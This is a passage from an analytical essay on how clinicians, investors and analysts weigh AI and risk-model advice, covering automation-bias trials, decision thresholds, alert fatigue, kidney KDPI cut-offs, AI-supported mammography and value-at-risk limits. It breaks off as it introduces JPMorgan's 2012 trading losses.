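When the judgement is a number, researchers can also calculate the weight of advice:

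weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (tool's estimate − first estimate)

If a doctor first puts the risk of a disease at 30%, sees the tool's estimate of 80% and settles on 60%, she has moved 30 of the 50 points between her estimate and the tool's, a weight of 0.6. A weight of 0 means she ignored the tool, and 1 means she adopted its figure. A negative weight means she moved away from it.

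The measure is undefined if the tool's figure matches the first estimate, and erratic if the two are close. For example, a doctor at 30% who sees 31% and moves to 35% has a weight of 5. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moved halfway to the tool's figure or one in which half ignored it and half copied it. If the tool displays only a category, researchers can't calculate a weight.

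### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale radiologists use to classify breast findings and decide what to do next. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

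Jabbour and colleagues published a larger trial in the medical journal JAMA later that year. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, hospital clinicians in 13 American states read accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They assessed two patients unaided and six with predictions from an AI model, which was systematically biased for some patients. The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, reports that 226 clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions and 231 did not. That makes 457 clinicians, fewer than the 572 participants AuntMinnieEurope reports.

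*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

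The table shows the percentage of correct answers in each trial.

| Participants | Alone | With correct or ordinary advice | With wrong or biased advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (11) | Not measured | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (11) | Not measured | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced radiologists (5) | Not measured | 82.3 | 45.5 |
| Hospital clinicians, prediction only | 73.0 | 75.9 | 61.7 |
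| Hospital clinicians, prediction and explanation | 73.0 | 77.4 | 63.9 |
| AI-trained physicians, first-choice diagnosis | Not measured | 90.5 | 76.1 (errors in half the cases) |

The drop among the mammogram readers is very large. Inexperienced readers (five months of reading mammograms on average, according to Diagnostic Imaging) gave the right category for about 2 of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions. They were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. Experience helped, but the most experienced group had only five readers, so its 45.5% is a rough figure.

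The "Not measured" entries limit what we can conclude from the drops. Dratsch and colleagues compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, but had no readings without the system. If the inexperienced readers would have got 60% right alone, the correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and the wrong ones lowered it by 40. If they would have got 40% right, the wrong ones lowered it by only 20. The Pakistani trial also didn't measure unaided performance. The trial in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) and the study by Jabbour and colleagues both included clinicians' unaided decisions.

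In Jabbour's trial, ordinary predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points over the unaided baseline and biased ones lowered it by 11.3. With effects of that size, clinicians would be more accurate without the tool if more than about one prediction in five were biased. Clinicians who saw explanations alongside the biased predictions scored only 2.2 points higher than those who didn't, and the difference was not statistically significant.

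The 76.1% figure for the AI-trained physicians understates the effect of the errors because it covers all six cases, and only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered accuracy by about 29 points where they occurred. These physicians would still have named the right diagnosis first in about six out of ten cases with flawed advice. Consulting the model was voluntary, so some of them may not have looked at that advice.

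The Pakistani trial had no untrained group, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The trial therefore shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the problem, but not whether the training reduced it.

Participants who followed wrong advice may not have taken it as certain. The mammogram readers had good reason to trust the system at first, because its first ten suggestions were all correct. Someone who initially considered every accuracy rate from 0 to 100% equally likely should estimate the system's accuracy at 11/12, or 92%, after ten correct suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues asked the radiologists how accurate the system seemed and how confident they were in their own ratings, but not how likely a particular suggestion was to be right.

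Some of the effect may not be specific to machines, and wrong advice from a colleague might lead to similar mistakes. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made physicians less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

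AI tools can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. The same readers did better on the same cases without any AI prompts, so the absence of correct prompts cannot explain the fall. But the study was small, and the researchers chose an unusually high share of cases that the AI got wrong.

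### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

In a 2023 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch suggested that showing the probability of each output might reduce automation bias. The system in his experiment had displayed a category and a heatmap, but no probability. The results look quite different in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in which the tool displayed probabilities and the radiologists were asked for their own.

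The 227 radiologists came mostly from companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers. They assessed chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford, with or without the patient's clinical history and with or without the AI's probabilities for various abnormalities. For each finding, they moved a slider to give their own probability and stated whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Five chest specialists also assessed every patient, and their average opinion served as the correct answer, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the specialists.

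To measure the AI's influence, the researchers needed judgements of the same patient with and without it. But a radiologist who reads the same X-ray twice may remember the AI's answer, or may notice more the second time. One group of 33 radiologists assessed 60 patients four times each, at least two weeks apart. Another group of 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it, so nobody could remember an AI prediction during the unaided reading. The main findings held in both designs.

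The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. Seeing its probabilities reduced the average distance between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, roughly what would happen if every radiologist had a weight of advice of 0.18. Yet their accuracy did not improve on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, helped a little, so the radiologists had useful information to add. The researchers calculated that an ideal combination of the AI's estimates and the radiologists' would have reached an AUC of 0.88.

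Average accuracy stayed flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a very low probability of an abnormality, and less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. The AI also tended to improve the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure and reduce the accuracy of those who had been confident that the abnormality was absent. 48% of the radiologists improved.

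Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how much influence each source of information had. The model that fitted best was

final log-odds = 0.26 × (log of the AI's likelihood ratio) + 0.88 × (radiologist's own log-odds)

The likelihood ratio here is for the AI's output alone. If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, an ideal reader would give both terms a weight of 1. With a weight of 0.26, an AI output that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 1.8. The 0.26 is on a logarithmic scale and is not a weight of advice.

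This is clear evidence of under-weighting, but under-weighting alone can't explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists less accurate. A radiologist who gives good evidence too little weight still adjusts her estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. If the evidence changes her decision, it would also have changed it had she given it full weight. On average, she should therefore do at least as well as she would without the AI.

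### Counting the same evidence twice

The researchers attribute the losses to the radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

Suppose 20% of patients have an abnormality, which is odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist studies the X-ray and puts the probability at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The image has multiplied the odds by 4. The AI also gives 50%. If its estimate rested on separate evidence, such as a blood test, she should multiply the odds by 4 again:

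1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, which is a probability of 80%

But if the AI responded to the same shadow on the same X-ray, its output gives her no new evidence. The answer is still 50%, because moving to 80% would count the shadow twice.

Under the fitted model, a typical radiologist in this position would move to about 59%. That is far too low if the AI's evidence is independent of hers and 9 points too high if it is redundant. The same radiologist can therefore give the AI too little weight and double count its evidence at the same time. Usually the AI's evidence is partly independent, because the AI may have noticed something in the image that she missed.

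Double counting can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and the AI gives 30%. If she treats the AI as independent of her own reading, she will raise her estimate, because 30% is above the 20% base rate and so mildly supports an abnormality. But if the AI usually gives a much higher probability when such a shadow is serious, 30% is evidence against an abnormality and she should lower her estimate. In the data, when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists reported higher probabilities with it than without it, while an ideal reader would have reported lower ones.

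For a more direct test, Agarwal and colleagues sorted cases by whether the AI should help or harm radiologists who double count. The average gap between the radiologists' probability and the specialists' verdict shrank by 9.5 percentage points in cases where the theory predicted help and grew by 4.2 points in cases where it predicted harm. The researchers also considered whether radiologists might raise their estimates but never lower them, perhaps for fear of liability. That rule fitted less well, because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent.

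The researchers planned the experiment's main comparisons in advance, but not this model, so there is more reason for caution about the weights than about the finding that accuracy did not improve. The calculation also depends on a radiologist's stated probabilities reflecting all the information that she and the AI both got from the image.

Some radiologists under-weighted an AI's predictions, while those in Dratsch's study made errors by following them. These results differ partly because the experiments measured different things. Suppose a radiologist gives a patient without the abnormality a 10% probability of having it, and the AI wrongly gives 95%. With the base rate still at 20%, the fitted model predicts that she will move to about 31%. If she recommends follow-up for anyone above 25%, she will now make a mistake that she would not have made alone, and a trial that records only decisions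 will count it as over-reliance. If she had given the AI full weight, she would have moved to 89%. Under-weighting the AI made her estimate less wrong here, but it would make her less accurate across the many cases in which the AI is right.

The AI's output also differed between the experiments. The chest radiologists saw a percentage, whereas the mammogram readers saw only a category and could not tell a near-certain suggestion from a borderline one. The experiments differ in too many other ways to conclude that the percentage explains the different results.

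### When the tool gives only a verdict

When an AI gives only a verdict, the reader has to guess how strong the evidence behind it is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people do this in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. They recruited 377 Americans online, who had no professional stake in the task, showed them photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate.

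On average, participants moved their estimates 7 percentage points towards the verdict. How far they moved depended heavily on their earlier estimate. When that was above about 62%, a verdict of "over 21" changed it very little on average. People moved furthest when the verdict contradicted a belief they had held with near certainty. Roughly half of the participants had received details of the AI's training and accuracy, and they showed the same patterns.

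These results raise a question about the kind of equation that Agarwal and colleagues fitted, in which the same evidence shifts a probability most near the middle of the scale and least near 0% and 100%. Kovach and colleagues observed the reverse, and two other models fitted their data better. This suggests that a weight estimated for one form of output may not apply to another. It doesn't refute the radiology result, since the radiologists saw probabilities and had professional knowledge of the images. Kovach and colleagues also point out that when people don't know how a tool produces its verdicts, there is no single correct amount by which to change their estimates. Without further assumptions, we therefore can't say whether the participants who lacked accuracy information reacted too much or too little.

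In a study by Bolton and colleagues (2025), clinicians often kept to their own decision when an AI system's recommendation was wrong. The system advised on when to switch hospital patients from intravenous to oral antibiotics. Forty-two clinicians from 23 British hospitals each decided 12 written cases, some with the usual information and some with added recommendations from the AI and from software based on clinical guidelines.

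Unlike the mammogram readers, the clinicians could consult a national decision aid and compare the AI with the guideline software. The recommendations had the clearest influence in a case where both systems advised against switching. Most clinicians who didn't see the recommendations chose to switch, while most of those who saw them did not. Across all the cases, the recommendations made switching less likely, but half the participants disagreed that the AI had changed their decisions. Asking professionals whether a tool influences them is therefore a poor substitute for comparing their decisions with and without it.

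Under-use may also explain why physicians gained little from GPT-4 in a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, or they may have asked the model poor questions and never received those suggestions. The trial did not test which happened, so it shows that physicians could have gained more from GPT-4, but not necessarily that they under-weighted its suggestions.

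### Managers, investors and analysts

In financial experiments, researchers can rarely choose to show participants a wrong prediction, because nobody knows the right answer when the participants make their own forecasts. Researchers either wait for the outcome or measure how far participants move towards the prediction without judging whether they should.

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) summarises an experiment reported in the *Harvard Business Review*. More than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and forecast the price one month ahead. Some then consulted ChatGPT, while the rest discussed the share in small groups. The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, and the discussion groups lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original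 ones, while the discussion groups' revised forecasts proved more accurate.

The participants were not professional forecasters. The experiment also followed only Nvidia's share price over one month, so every forecast was judged against the same outcome. If the price had jumped that month, the more optimistic group might well have been more accurate. 300 forecasts of one price provide much less evidence about accuracy than 300 forecasts of different prices. The evidence for the shift towards optimism is stronger, because it doesn't depend on what the price did next. The ChatGPT version in the experiment had no live market data, and a model that could look up recent news might have had a different effect.

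The researchers also reported that ChatGPT made the executives overconfident, citing as evidence that more of them gave forecasts with decimals. But a person can forecast $130.25 rather than $130 and still expect to be wrong by $20. Asking each participant for an 80% prediction interval would have been a better test. The experiment also cannot show how much weight the executives gave ChatGPT's advice, because they held their own conversations with it and did not all start from the same forecast.

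Another set of experiments gave all participants the same forecast and found the opposite tendency. In August 2024, researchers told 1,800 Americans with investment experience that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would return 5% over the next 12 months. They attributed the forecast to analysts at Goldman Sachs, to Goldman Sachs analysts using AI, or to an AI model alone. Beforehand, participants had expected an average return of 8.3%. They revised their expectations less towards the forecast if it was attributed wholly or partly to AI, and considered it less credible. In a follow-up with 600 people, replacing "AI model" with the more familiar "ChatGPT" did not increase trust. Another 600 saw the forecast before they learned its source, and found it less credible after learning that it came from AI.

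These participants were private investors, not analysts. The figure and the reasoning were identical in every version, so the label alone led them to give the AI forecast less weight. This may not have been a mistake, because giving AI forecasts less weight is sensible if they are less accurate than those of Goldman Sachs analysts. A trial would have to compare the accuracy of the two kinds of forecast over many periods to show that the investors gave the AI too little weight.

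Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, cite a survey by Christ and colleagues (2025) in which 58% of professional analysts remained reluctant to adopt generative AI in their research. Only 9% reported that it improved forecast accuracy, while 55% had concerns about accuracy or bias. The survey recorded attitudes, so it can't show whether a sceptical analyst with a deadline changes a forecast after reading the software's output.

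Xue and colleagues studied analysts' published reports from before and after December 2023, when FactSet, a financial data company, added a generative AI assistant to its platform. They compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that relied on other platforms, using 46,853 report-company pairs. After the assistant was added, reports that cited FactSet drew on 26% more sources and 21% more analytical methods, but their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts.

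The decline was concentrated among analysts who covered more complex portfolios, worked in smaller teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. A machine-learning model that used the same observable information showed no similar decline, which suggests that the information was sound but the analysts had too little time to sort through it. Lack of time is a different problem from believing a wrong prediction, although both can make a forecast worse. The data come from professional forecasters with reputations at stake. However, Xue and colleagues could see which reports cited FactSet but not which analysts had used the assistant or what output they had received, so they could not count how often analysts changed their minds for better or for worse.

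### From written cases to daily practice

In most of the medical experiments, the participants' decisions had no consequences for a patient. Participants reading a written case, or vignette, usually have all the available facts on one page and cannot examine the patient again or wait for another test. They may rely more on the tool because they have fewer ways to check it. But a doctor on a busy ward may have less time for checking than the experiment allowed, so reliance in practice could be higher or lower than in the experiment.

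The rate of planted errors also affects the results. In Dratsch's main set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, which Sánchez considers far above the rate for systems in clinical use. If inexperienced readers always responded as they did in the experiment, they would rate about 62% of mammograms correctly with a tool that was wrong 30% of the time, and 77% with one that was wrong 5% of the time. But their response would probably change with the error rate. People who rarely see a tool fail have less reason to check it, so they might follow an even larger share of its errors. Those who often see it fail might stop using it, even when it is right.

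Simulated tools may also make different errors from real ones. The mammography system did not exist, and the researchers chose its errors. A real model tends to fail on particular kinds of image, such as scans from unfamiliar equipment, and experienced users may learn to recognise them. Its errors may also be harder to notice than planted ones. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by using a working model's output on real X-rays, with an interface similar to the one radiologists normally use. Their participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the patients, so carelessness probably does not explain the results, although no patient's care depended on their answers.

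Trials in routine care can measure patient outcomes directly. Sánchez reports on a trial in the Swedish breast-screening programme that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI. Any harm from wrong suggestions did not outweigh the benefit on these measures. The result applies to that system in that programme, and the overall detection rate does not measure how often radiologists abandoned a correct judgement.

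An experiment that lasts an afternoon also cannot show what happens after months of use. Sánchez describes a study at four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies performed without AI, experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% during the three months after. The doctors may have come to depend on the AI, but the study had no comparison group, so a change in the kind of patients they saw could also have caused the fall.

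## Turning a probability into an alert, a risk category or a limit

A radiologist who recommends follow-up for every patient whose predicted probability is above 25% is using a threshold. Whether 25% is the right threshold depends on how much harm missed cases and unnecessary follow-ups cause, so even perfectly calibrated probabilities are not enough to choose it.

Let H be the harm of acting on a case without the condition, such as giving antibiotics to a patient who has no infection. Let B be the net benefit of acting on a case with it. For a patient who has the condition with probability p, acting brings a gain of B with probability p and a loss of H with probability 1 − p. On average it does more good than harm when

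p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

If B is nine times H, the threshold is 10%. Among ten patients who each have a 10% risk, treatment helps one by 9H and harms nine by H each, so the gains and losses cancel. At 11%, treatment is worthwhile, although 89% of patients at that risk do not have the condition.

The same arithmetic shows how an existing threshold weighs the harm of one error against the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. A man who would want the biopsy at 5% considers it 19 times as harmful. A hospital that sets one threshold for everybody makes this judgement for its patients, even if nobody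 there has calculated the ratio.

The rule works only if p is calibrated. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* cites a prostate cancer model that did worse than offering a biopsy to every man at elevated risk, because it underestimated the risk.

An alert can therefore be appropriate even when the patient probably does not have the condition. The usual wording, such as "Possible sepsis", hides this because it reads as an opinion about the diagnosis, when the reason for the alert is that missing a case would be much worse than checking needlessly. A doctor who judges the tool by how often the diagnosis proves correct may decide that it is useless, even if the threshold is set correctly.

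One alert also has to cover several possible actions. Repeating a patient's vital signs does very little harm, so the benefit might be 99 times the harm, which puts the threshold at 1%. For antibiotics the ratio might be 9 and the threshold 10%, and for a transfer to intensive care the ratio might be 3 and the threshold 25%. With these invented ratios, a patient at 15% should have the checks and the antibiotics but not the transfer, while a patient at 60% should have all three. An alert set at 10% looks the same for both.

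### The price of catching more cases

The sepsis tool from the first section flagged 30 of the 50 inpatients with sepsis and 95 of the 950 without it. Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold so that the tool flags 40 of the 50 and 238 of the 950. The tool then flags ten more cases but raises 143 more false alarms, about 14 for each extra case. The change is worthwhile only if B is more than about 14 times H.

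Lowering the threshold adds 153 alerts, of which only 10, or 6.5%, are true. If B is nine times H, acting on alerts does more good than harm only when more than 10% of them are true, so the additional alerts do harm on balance. A hospital could miss this if it looked only at the overall positive predictive value, which is 14% (40 of 278 alerts) because it includes the alerts the hospital already had.

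Decision curve analysis, a method for comparing such policies, puts cases and false alarms on one scale:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × (threshold / (1 − threshold))

Here n is the number of patients, and the last factor equals H/B. The table gives the result per 1,000 patients, where a value of 1 is equivalent to finding one septic patient with no false alarms.

| Policy | Septic patients flagged | False alarms | Net benefit if B = 9H | Net benefit if B = 20H |
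|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert for nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher threshold | 30 | 95 | 19.4 | 25.3 |
| Lower threshold | 40 | 238 | 13.6 | 28.1 |
| Alert for everybody | 50 | 950 | −55.6 | 2.5 |

Which policy is better depends on the ratio of harms, which patient data cannot determine. Researchers can help by reporting results for a range of ratios. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a 2026 study of heart patients, gives the consequences per 1,000 patients at thresholds from 5% to 30%, so a hospital can find the row that matches its own view of the harms.

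Many researchers choose the threshold by maximising Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* describes this as the usual practice. In the sepsis example, J is 0.50 at the higher threshold and 0.55 at the lower one, so this method selects the lower one. J divides the cases found by the 50 patients with sepsis and the false alarms by the 950 without it, so one case implicitly counts as much as 19 false alarms. That ratio depends on how rare sepsis is in this hospital, not on how harmful a missed case would be. On a ward where 1% of patients have sepsis, one case would count as much as 99 false alarms.

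### When clinicians dismiss the alert

The net benefit table weights every false alarm equally. But an alarm may also make staff less likely to respond to the next one, an effect known as alert fatigue. If staff act on 90% of the 125 alerts from the higher threshold, they reach 27 septic patients, but if they act on only 60% of the 278 alerts from the lower threshold, they reach 24. Lowering the threshold helps more septic patients only if the response rate stays above three-quarters of its level at the higher threshold.

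Clinicians dismiss many alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study by Phansalkar and colleagues in which clinicians in different health systems overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* mentions override rates above 90% and warns that overriding can become a habit that extends to true alerts.

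Override rates can be much lower. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on 2,361 alerts between 2020 and 2024 about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Prescribers overrode 882 of them, or 37%. The rate hardly changed over the five years but differed widely between specialties. It was 4% in emergency care, 52% in family and internal medicine, and 57% in rheumatology.

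Nearly all those overrides, 845 of the 882, concerned patients who had already received a drug of this kind. Prescribers overrode 60% of the alerts for such patients and about 4% of the alerts for everyone else. They may have known that the patient tolerated the drug, which is a sensible reason to continue, but the counts are also consistent with prescribers renewing old prescriptions without much thought.

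An override rate alone can't distinguish good judgement from fatigue. Of the sepsis tool's original 125 alerts, 95 were false and 30 were correct. A team that dismissed exactly those 95 would have an override rate of 76% and would respond to every septic patient the tool had flagged. A team that dismissed 76% of its alerts at random would have the same rate but ignore about 23 of the 30 correct ones. To tell these teams apart, the hospital has to find out what happened to the patients whose alerts they dismissed. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, warns against equating overrides with fatigue or unsafe care. It recommends that managers also look at response times, the reasons clinicians give and what happens to patients afterwards.

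Clinicians are sometimes right to override an alert because it fires at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* includes a faulty reminder to verify a new inpatient's home medications. It fired when physicians opened the medication list before the pharmacists had finished their part, a timing problem that retraining physicians to take alerts seriously would not fix.

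Removing alerts can help more than urging people to read them. *Using shared clinical decision support* describes a large academic hospital where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which a later review judged clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce a quarter as many alerts, and clinicians accepted the new version more readily. If the redesign removed only insignificant alerts, the share that were clinically significant would have risen from about one in twelve to about one in three.

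Most of these figures concern drug alerts, which typically follow fixed rules and don't use an estimated probability. The figures are good evidence that frequent interruptions lose their effect, but weaker evidence of how clinicians would treat an AI risk score, particularly one shown on a screen without interrupting them.

### Kidneys on either side of a line

An alert divides patients into two groups, and patients near the dividing line may get very different treatment for little reason. Deceased-donor kidneys in the United States are an unusually good test of this. Each has a Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), which combines the donor's age, body size, medical history and cause of death into a percentile. A KDPI of 85% means that a kidney is riskier than 85% of kidneys in a reference group of recent donors, but it is easily misread as an 85% chance of failure. According to *Comparative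 analysis of outcomes in high KDPI spectrum kidney transplants*, 64% of transplanted kidneys with an index of 85% or more survived five years.

Kidneys with a KDPI above 85% are informally labelled "high KDPI", and recipients must give additional consent. Transplant programmes reject many of them. *Fixing a Mismatch* reports that fewer than 10% of kidneys with an index below 20% are discarded, while the share can exceed 50% at higher values. Kidneys with a high index are worse on average, so this gap does not show that the label causes discards.

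Researchers can get closer to the cause by comparing kidneys just above and just below the 85% line. These kidneys are almost the same, so a sudden jump in discards must come from something else that changes at the line. *Diagnostic Thresholds, Written Consent Requirements, and the Utilization of Scarce Organs*, which uses records of all American donors and recipients, attributes a difference of 2.6 percentage points in discard rates to a break in how the KDPI was presented. An earlier label, used from 2002 to 2014, had cut-offs based on the donor's age, which produced differences of 4.0 and 5.4 points.

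*Identical Kidneys Are Discarded at Higher Rates When Labeled as High KDPI*, a conference abstract by Crannell and colleagues, compares kidneys with the same underlying risk score that fell on opposite sides of the cut-off in different years. This can happen because the cut-off moves every year with the previous year's donors. It reports that the kidneys above the cut-off were discarded more often. Transplant practice and waiting lists also change from year to year, so the label may not explain all of the difference.

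Surgeons misreading a label probably doesn't explain all of this, because they know things about a kidney that the index leaves out. *Degree of Glomerulosclerosis in Procurement Kidney Biopsies from Marginal Donor Kidneys* examined 22,006 kidneys that all scored above 85% on the index. Transplant programmes discarded 33.6% of those whose biopsy showed little scarring and 77.4% of those with the most scarring. The amount of scarring was unrelated to the index, so the biopsy gave surgeons additional information, which they evidently used. The discard rate across the whole group was 48.5%, so a jump of 2.6 points at the 85% line looks fairly small.

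The label may also increase discards more through the procedures attached to it than by changing what surgeons believe about a kidney. *Diagnostic Thresholds* found that the written consent requirement substantially reduced how many patients were offered a kidney before it was discarded, and concludes that this can explain most of the increase in discards. Even a surgeon who understood the index perfectly would have fewer patients who had agreed in advance to accept such a kidney. Biopsies also became much more common above the older label's age cut-offs, so some of the extra discards may reflect real defects that would otherwise have been missed.

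The evidence that the cutoff itself changes what happens to kidneys is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that surgeons mistake the label for a fact about the kidney is weak. The jump in the discard rate at the cutoff also doesn't show which side has the right rate. Programmes may be rejecting too many kidneys just above the cutoff or accepting too many just below it. Rejecting a kidney can harm patients, since *Comparative analysis* notes that 30% of candidates whose doctors decline a kidney for them later die or leave the waiting list without a transplant.

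A single cutoff also ignores the recipient. *Rethinking High‐KDPI Kidneys* points out that the index describes only the donor and omits the recipient's other illnesses and the kidney's time in cold storage. In the formula, B and H differ between patients. A kidney likely to last six or seven years may be an excellent offer for a 70-year-old on dialysis but a poor one for a 30-year-old who can safely wait.

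### A category that decides how many people look

MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial from the previous section, used a risk category with much better results. An AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as in standard reading.

The main risk was that a single tired reader would miss a cancer that a second reader would have caught. Such cancers tend to appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would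 count as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and the interval's upper limit, an 18% increase, just meets that standard. The result is compatible with a useful reduction or a modest increase, so it does not establish that interval cancers became rarer.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so more cancers were found without recalling more healthy women by mistake. Extra detection can still do harm if some of the cancers would never have caused trouble. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, says such cancers are unlikely to explain the gain, because most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. AJMC, an American journal on managed care, notes that the trial took place in one country and covered one screening round, and that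 the results might have been different with less experienced radiologists.

The trial may have succeeded partly because a wrong category did limited damage. If a woman with cancer received a score of 4, one radiologist still examined her mammogram instead of two. By contrast, a kidney misclassified by the 85% cutoff may never be transplanted. The trial cannot confirm this explanation, because the system also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas, and the results do not separate the effect of that help from the effect of the scores.

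Whether a mammogram scores 10 also depends on the version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5%. That is an improvement if the newer version did not simply give more mammograms a 10. For interval cancers, the share was about 45% with both versions. If a screening programme updates the software but keeps its rule of two readers for a score of 10, it changes which women get a second reader.

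### Limits on trading losses

Banks use value at risk (VaR) similarly. If a trading desk's VaR exceeds its limit, managers should either make the traders reduce their positions or approve an exception.

Because VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond it, two very different portfolios can satisfy the same limit. Suppose each has a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million. On the worst 1% of days, the first always loses $11 million. The second loses $11 million on half of those days and $100 million on the other half. Expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 1% of days, is $11 million for the first portfolio and $55.5 million for the second, so a limit on expected shortfall would distinguish them.

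VaR limits can also give traders an incentive to move risk into rare, large losses that VaR does not count. Suppose a desk insures a client against an event that has a 0.7% chance of happening on any day and would cost the desk $100 million. The desk loses nothing on 99.3% of days, so its 99% VaR is zero, and it would still be zero if the payout were $1 billion. If a second desk at the same bank sells the same insurance against an unrelated event, its VaR is also zero. But the chance that the bank has to pay out on at least one contract on a given day is about 1.4%, so the bank's VaR is $100 million. The bank may therefore far exceed its VaR limit even though both desks are within theirs, however strict those are.

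Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes, is more sensible here. Each desk loses $100 million in 0.7 percentage points of that 1% and nothing in the rest, so its expected shortfall is $70 million. For both desks together it is about $100 million, less than the $140 million sum because the two losses rarely coincide.

However, expected shortfall depends on the rarest days, about which a bank has the least data. A year of trading contains only two or three days in the worst 1%, so a single crash entering or leaving the record can change the average a lot. A bank also cannot check the figure just by counting breaches, as it can with VaR, because the size of each loss matters.

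### JPMorgan's new model in 2012

In early 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that work like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes how the bank's risk limits failed to prevent the loss.

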